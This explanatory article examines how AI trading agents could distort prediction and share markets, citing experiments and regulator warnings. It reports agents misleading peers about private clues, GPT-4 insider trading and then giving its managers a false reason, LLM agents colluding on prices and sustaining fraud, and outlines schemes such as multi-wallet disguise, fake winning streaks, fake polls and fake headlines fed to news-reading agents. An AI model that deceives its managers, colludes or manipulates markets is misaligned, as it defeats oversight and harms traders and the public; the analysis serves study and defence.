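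The agents also withheld information. In the main experiment, their public comments were much shorter than their private notes in 99% of markets. Some misled the others about their clues, and this became more common after Galanis told the agents about earlier results. They timed their disclosures poorly, revealing more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, as if the market were about to close, even when it had nine rounds and they would need their secrets again. Telling them to think ahead made no difference.

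*Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026) studied price bubbles by giving 20 or 24 agents cash and shares and letting them trade for 20 rounds. Cash earned 5% interest per round, and each share paid an average dividend of 0.70 per round, so a share was worth 14 (5% of 14 is 0.70). An agent that paid 20 for a share would earn only 3.5% per round in dividends. Bubbles still formed in some markets. The agents expected recent price rises to continue, and their written reasoning during bubbles described chasing the trend and riding the bubble. They also acted on their forecasts more consistently than human investors usually do.

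The shares in this experiment had a known value and a fixed payment at the end, so an event contract's settlement value may not protect it against such bubbles. A more important difference is that the agents could not bet against an overpriced share by borrowing and selling it, while anyone on a prediction market who thinks "yes" is too expensive can buy "no". Ouyang and Sui could also make bubbles smaller or larger by changing the agents' instructions. A company that supplies the same instructions to thousands of customers could therefore affect a market's stability without placing a trade.

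Concern about dishonest trading agents goes back to at least 2023, when Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research gave GPT-4 a simulated job managing shares. The model received a tip about an unannounced merger and traded on it, although it knew its managers disapproved of insider trading. It then gave them a different reason for the trade.

GPT-4 is now far out of date, but other agents have since behaved similarly. *Your Agent Says Yes* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Byrd in which a trading program used a language model to influence the traders it dealt with. It also cites Fish and colleagues, who found that language-model agents can learn to collude on prices, and Erlei and Meub, who found that agents acting as experts can keep up a fraud when the other side knows less.

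*Your Agent Says Yes* examines how a supervisor of such agents can miss manipulation by judging each request separately. One agent asks to buy 2,000 contracts, another to post a comment about the candidate's momentum, and a third to send the new price to a reporter. The supervisor might approve all three. To see the manipulation, she has to connect the messages, the trades and the price over time.

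### Many accounts with one owner

Fortune (2025) notes that a Polymarket trader can create and control several pseudonymous wallets. Trading $100,000 through 100 wallets moves a price about as far as trading it through one, but it hides how few people are behind the move.

A person who ran 100 wallets by hand would probably fall into patterns, such as buying similar amounts at similar times. An AI agent could give each wallet its own inactive hours, choice of subjects and history of small bets. An analyst looking for wallets that behaved alike would then find much less evidence.

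An AI agent could also build a false reputation to attract traders who copy successful accounts. Gillison (2026), in *More than 150 Polymarket wallets may have traded on military secrets*, reported a case of such copying from June 2025. A suspected insider bet on US military action in Iran hours before the strikes. A bot then bet $200,000 on the same outcome, and a large trader bet $100,000.

Suppose a manipulator has 16 wallets and finds four contracts priced at 50 cents. Eight wallets bet on "yes" in the first contract and eight bet the same amount on "no". The eight winners split the same way on the second contract, the remaining four on the third and the last two on the fourth. One wallet now has four wins out of four. The gains and losses cancel, so this costs her little more than the fees. If bots copy that wallet's next bet, their money helps her push the price to a false level.

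Copiers can defend themselves by requiring a longer winning streak, since each extra win doubles the number of wallets the manipulator needs. Ten straight wins would take 1,024 wallets. Copying also seems to pay badly. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* puts the average return at −1% for bots and 132% for the wallets it considers likely insiders. If copiers also started losing money to fake insiders, many would presumably stop. On a regulated exchange, identity checks remove most of this problem unless the manipulator pays other people to open accounts.

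### Many agents with the same mistake

A false price should not survive long if ten traders check it independently. If each has a 70% chance of noticing the error, all ten will miss it only about six times in a million. If they all use the same model and make identical mistakes, they will all miss it 30% of the time.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often language-model agents are wrong together. They had agents bet on quiz questions with one correct answer and one incorrect answer. They then used a standard formula to estimate how many independent forecasters the group was worth:

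effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Here N is the number of agents, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all the agents make the same errors. The correlation was about 0.70 for agents that used the same model and about 0.40 for agents that used different models.

| Agents | Correlation of errors | Independent forecasters they are worth |
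|---|---|---|
| 10, no shared errors | 0 | 10 |
| 10, different models | 0.40 | 2.2 |
| 1,000, different models | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| 10, same model | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| 1,000, same model | 0.70 | 1.4 |

Adding more copies of the same model to a market hardly improves its accuracy. A market of ten agents with the same model was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent answering alone.

Begin and colleagues traced much of the similarity to preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers that people or other models rate highly. In one model with 70 billion parameters, this stage raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 68% to 78%. The same training can therefore make each agent more accurate while making the group less diverse.

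A manipulator who rents the model that most other traders use can ask it about hundreds of contracts and find those where it is confidently wrong. If she then pushes a price toward the model's error, few traders will bet against her, and some agents may even buy alongside her.

The problem is probably smaller in real markets than in the experiment. The models were small by current standards, and the questions came from a test of popular misconceptions, which models tend to share. Traders on Kalshi can also give their agents different data and instructions. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic, statistician and specialist, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44, with no loss of accuracy. Sharing a model also does no harm on questions the model gets right, and better models get more of them right.

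### Trades that come with their own news

A manipulator who only buys contracts has to pay for the whole price move herself. If she also publishes a convincing fake poll, other traders may believe it and buy too, which saves her money. She may even sell them her contracts at a profit. An AI agent can write the poll report, create a website for it, post about it from many accounts and buy just before the first post appears.

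Trading agents that read the news automatically are an obvious target for manipulation. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) reviewed 15 published designs for trading agents based on language models. They warn that developers copy a few designs, which share models and news feeds, so one false story can reach many agents at once. None of the papers described a system that both traced a news item's origin and checked it against other sources. In the seven designs with published code, nothing outside the language model limited an agent's losses or position sizes.

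Wang and Saxena then used the agents' decisions to drive a simulated market. With 400 agents, one fake headline crashed the market in every run. In another test, 400 agents that sold when prices fell made a crash the size of the 2010 crash nearly twice as large.

Real markets have proved harder to manipulate. Kalshi, for example, said its prices barely reacted to Rahil Prakash's fake polls. The 15 designs also come from academic papers, and trading firms may have better safeguards that they don't publish.

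Spreading fake news is also riskier for a manipulator than buying silently, because investigators can examine the text, websites and accounts it leaves behind, and prosecutors can point to a deception, which a simple purchase may not involve. False news works best when the truth is hard to check quickly. A reporter can check a fake poll by calling the polling company within minutes, but may need days to confirm whether a foreign leader is ill.

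### Agents that learn from each other's prices

A human producer might miss a false price that lasts nine seconds, but software that reads prices continuously won't. One AI agent might put the price in an automated article, a second might read that article as news, and a third might raise its own forecast because the market and the article agree. The price, the article and the forecast would then look like three pieces of evidence, though they all came from a single trade.

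Meng and Chen (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*, model a related loop in share markets. They extend Kyle's model so that traders who use AI share some of their errors and prices affect what companies are really worth. The strength of the loop is

r = φρβ / λ′(φ)

- φ is the share of investors that use AI, from 0 to 1.
- ρ is how similar the AI systems' signals are, much like the correlation that Begin and colleagues measured.
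- β is how strongly a wrong price changes the true value. If β is 0.28 and a share worth $100 trades at $90, the share is worth $97.20 in the next period, perhaps because the company now has to pay more to borrow.
- λ′(φ) is the price impact, or how far a given amount of buying or selling moves the price. It depends on φ because AI traders change how the market responds to orders.

A shock moves the price, which changes the true value, and AI traders respond by moving the price again by r times the previous move. As this repeats, the total move is the original shock multiplied by 1 + r + r² + r³ and so on, which equals 1/(1 − r) if r is below 1. If r is 0.5, a 4-cent shock becomes 4 + 2 + 1 + 0.5 and so on, or 8 cents in all. If r is 0.8, the multiplier is 5 and the same shock grows to 20 cents.

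Meng and Chen's own estimate is much lower. They put r between 0.15 and 0.35, which gives a multiplier of 1.18 to 1.54 and would turn the 4-cent shock into about 5 or 6 cents. They did not measure this amplification directly. They inferred the ingredients from data on US shares and calculated the multiplier from them:

- They set φ at about 0.70 because the holdings of large investors had become more alike. Index funds could also explain some of that.
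- They set ρ at about 0.60 because the returns of investors that use AI were closer together than those of other investors. This assumes that the two groups' signals are otherwise about equally noisy.
- They set β at 0.28 because gaps between share prices and estimates of true value tended to last. They acknowledge that investors who were simply learning would produce the same pattern.

These three numbers multiply to about 0.12. To get r between 0.15 and 0.35, λ′ would have to be between about 0.34 and 0.78, so the answer depends heavily on the price impact.

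The role of λ′ is also debatable. A small price impact normally means that a market is deep and hard to move, but in this formula it makes r larger. Meng and Chen describe the fall in λ′ as a loss of depth, although their own list of symbols defines λ as the inverse of depth. One possible defence of the formula is that traders place larger orders when each order moves the price less, so a shared mistake involves more money. Even then, a single manipulator would have to spend more to move the deeper market.

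If β is zero, r is zero and nothing is amplified. In an election market, β would measure how much a higher price improves the candidate's real chances, for example by attracting donations. This effect has not yet been measured, and Nechepurenko starts by assuming it is zero, so Meng and Chen's numbers can't simply be applied to Kalshi or Polymarket.

Prediction markets can have a similar loop even when the price doesn't affect the event. In the formula that Smart and colleagues used, the price is the average of traders' estimates, weighted by their money. Suppose the true chance is 40%, a whale with 10% of the money buys as though victory were certain, and everyone else has an accurate estimate. The price is 46 cents. Now suppose some of the others use AI agents that simply accept the market price as their estimate:

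| Share of money that accepts the price | Multiplier | Price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 46 cents |
| 50% | 2 | 52 cents |
| 80% | 5 | 70 cents |

The agents that accept the price don't buy anything, because it always looks right to them. They help the whale only by not betting against her. If these agents hold 80% of the money, and the whale and her opponents hold 10% each, the price settles halfway between her estimate and theirs.

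Reliance on AI could also weaken officials' defences. In Meng and Chen's model, people who depend on AI gradually lose their own skill, which makes the change hard to reverse. The shift to AI took about eight years in their simulation, and the shift back took more than 15. These durations depend on assumptions about how fast skills fade. The concern is still reasonable, because an AI assistant that bases its estimate on the market can't independently check the price for an official.

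### The case for AI correctors

Traders can profit by correcting any false price, and AI agents make this much cheaper to do. In the small automated market described earlier, correcting a 5-cent push earns only about $5, but an agent might check the contract for 10 cents. Even after a dollar in fees, the trade would still be worth making.

But checking every market might not be profitable. Running the agent once a day on all 7,466 of the congressional markets that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective examined would cost about $750 a day. If 1% of them contained a $5 error, the agent would find errors worth about $375. A simple bot could first select the 300 contracts whose prices had moved sharply without any change in the polls. Checking only those would cost $30 and probably find most of the new errors. Together, the bot and the agent could watch the neglected markets where Rasooly and Rozzi's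 pushes lasted for weeks.

Some experimental evidence supports this. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) simulated a market with language-model agents, traders who bought and sold at random, and a market maker. With all three models tested, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as agents replaced random traders. This is not very surprising, since replacing random traders with well-informed ones of any kind should improve prices. But it does show that similar agents aren't necessarily a danger, because when they share accurate information, their agreement moves the price to the right level faster.

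Begin and colleagues also found some resistance to manipulation. When they told nine of the ten agents to bet against the truth, the market was still right about 60% of the time. Accuracy rose to 75% when the hostile agents stopped betting whenever prices were already strongly against them. A manipulator who cares about trading losses might hold back in the same way, but one with a large outside incentive would have no reason to.

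Agents might have corrected some pricing errors in the 2024 election markets. Crane and Strumpf calculated what a trader would have made by treating Polymarket's prices as correct and betting against Kalshi's. Before fees, this strategy returned 73 cents per dollar on the national presidential contests and 49 cents in the battleground states. It lost money in the governors' races, where treating Kalshi's prices as correct made 23 cents per dollar. The presidential results all depended on one election, so they don't prove that Polymarket's forecasts were better. Large price gaps between platforms also allow safer profits. If "yes" costs 55 cents on one platform and "no" costs 40 on the other, a trader who buys both gains 5 cents whoever wins, as long as both contracts settle the same way.

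Competition limits how far AI agents will correct false prices. In Galanis's experiment, an agent made more money when its own model was more capable, but less when the other agents were more capable. As better agents start correcting prices, each earns less, until the profit from correcting the remaining errors no longer covers the cost of finding them. Some prices would still be wrong, but by less and for less time than today.

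### Capital, independence and speed

Whether AI agents help or hurt a manipulator depends first on how much money the traders correcting the price bring and whether their estimates are independent. In the small race from earlier, the true chance of victory is 40%. A manipulator with $1,000 buys as though victory were certain, other traders have $3,000, and the price is 55 cents. AI agents now bring another $9,000.

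| How the agents estimate the chance | Price |
|---|---|
| From their own accurate research, at 40% | 44.6 cents |
| By accepting the market price | 55 cents |
| From a fake poll they all believe, at 60% | 58.5 cents |

The same $9,000 can remove most of the distortion, leave it unchanged or make it worse. A market's total volume and the number of agents trading there are poor predictors of which will happen. The manipulator can also use more money. She would need a total of $4,000 instead of $1,000 to get the price back to 55 cents against accurate agents, which might stop a campaign volunteer but not a government.

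To thwart a manipulator, traders must correct the price before the people or programs the manipulator wants to influence see it. AI agents can react within seconds, which should make a single large push much less useful. But bots that copy trades can react just as fast as agents that check them, and copying takes less work. If the copiers trade first, a price that was pushed up may rise further before it falls.

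Automated traders are also least active long before a market settles, when they would help political forecasts most. Bitquery found that machine-run wallets accounted for 55% of the money traded less than 15 minutes before settlement, but only 16% of the money traded more than a week before. Cheaper AI doesn't shorten the wait for settlement, so early election markets could remain easy to distort even after agents have made short-term markets very accurate.

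In Meng and Chen's simulations, a rule that slowed trading made the market less stable, because fast AI traders withdrew and slower traders could not replace them. Limiting how heavily investors relied on AI worked better, reducing price swings by 26%. Lowering the similarity between AI systems from 0.7 to 0.3 cut the multiplier from 1.52 to 1.08. A prediction market has no obvious way to limit either reliance on AI or similarity between systems, but it could ask traders which models their agents use, as Begin and colleagues suggest.

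### Official warnings

Central banks have warned about AI trading mainly because of its risks to the financial system. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee said that trading models might learn that periods of stress are profitable and act to make them more likely. It also warned that the models could collude or manipulate markets without their managers intending or knowing it. In simulations, Q-learning programs have learned to collude and create bubbles, which supports at least part of that concern. By 2024, according to Meng and Chen, the European Central Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, had all warned about the danger of AI systems behaving alike.

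Securities and derivatives regulators have focused on who is responsible for a trade and whether it breaks existing rules. The CFTC has said it will strictly police misconduct on prediction markets, according to Gillison, but it did not comment on the evidence that bots were copying suspected insiders. Copying a public trade is legal, even if the person who made it turns out to be a manipulator.

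A false election forecast could mislead millions of people without threatening any bank. A central bank that looks for crashes and unusual losses might therefore miss it, and a derivatives regulator might see only a small contract in which every trade was real.
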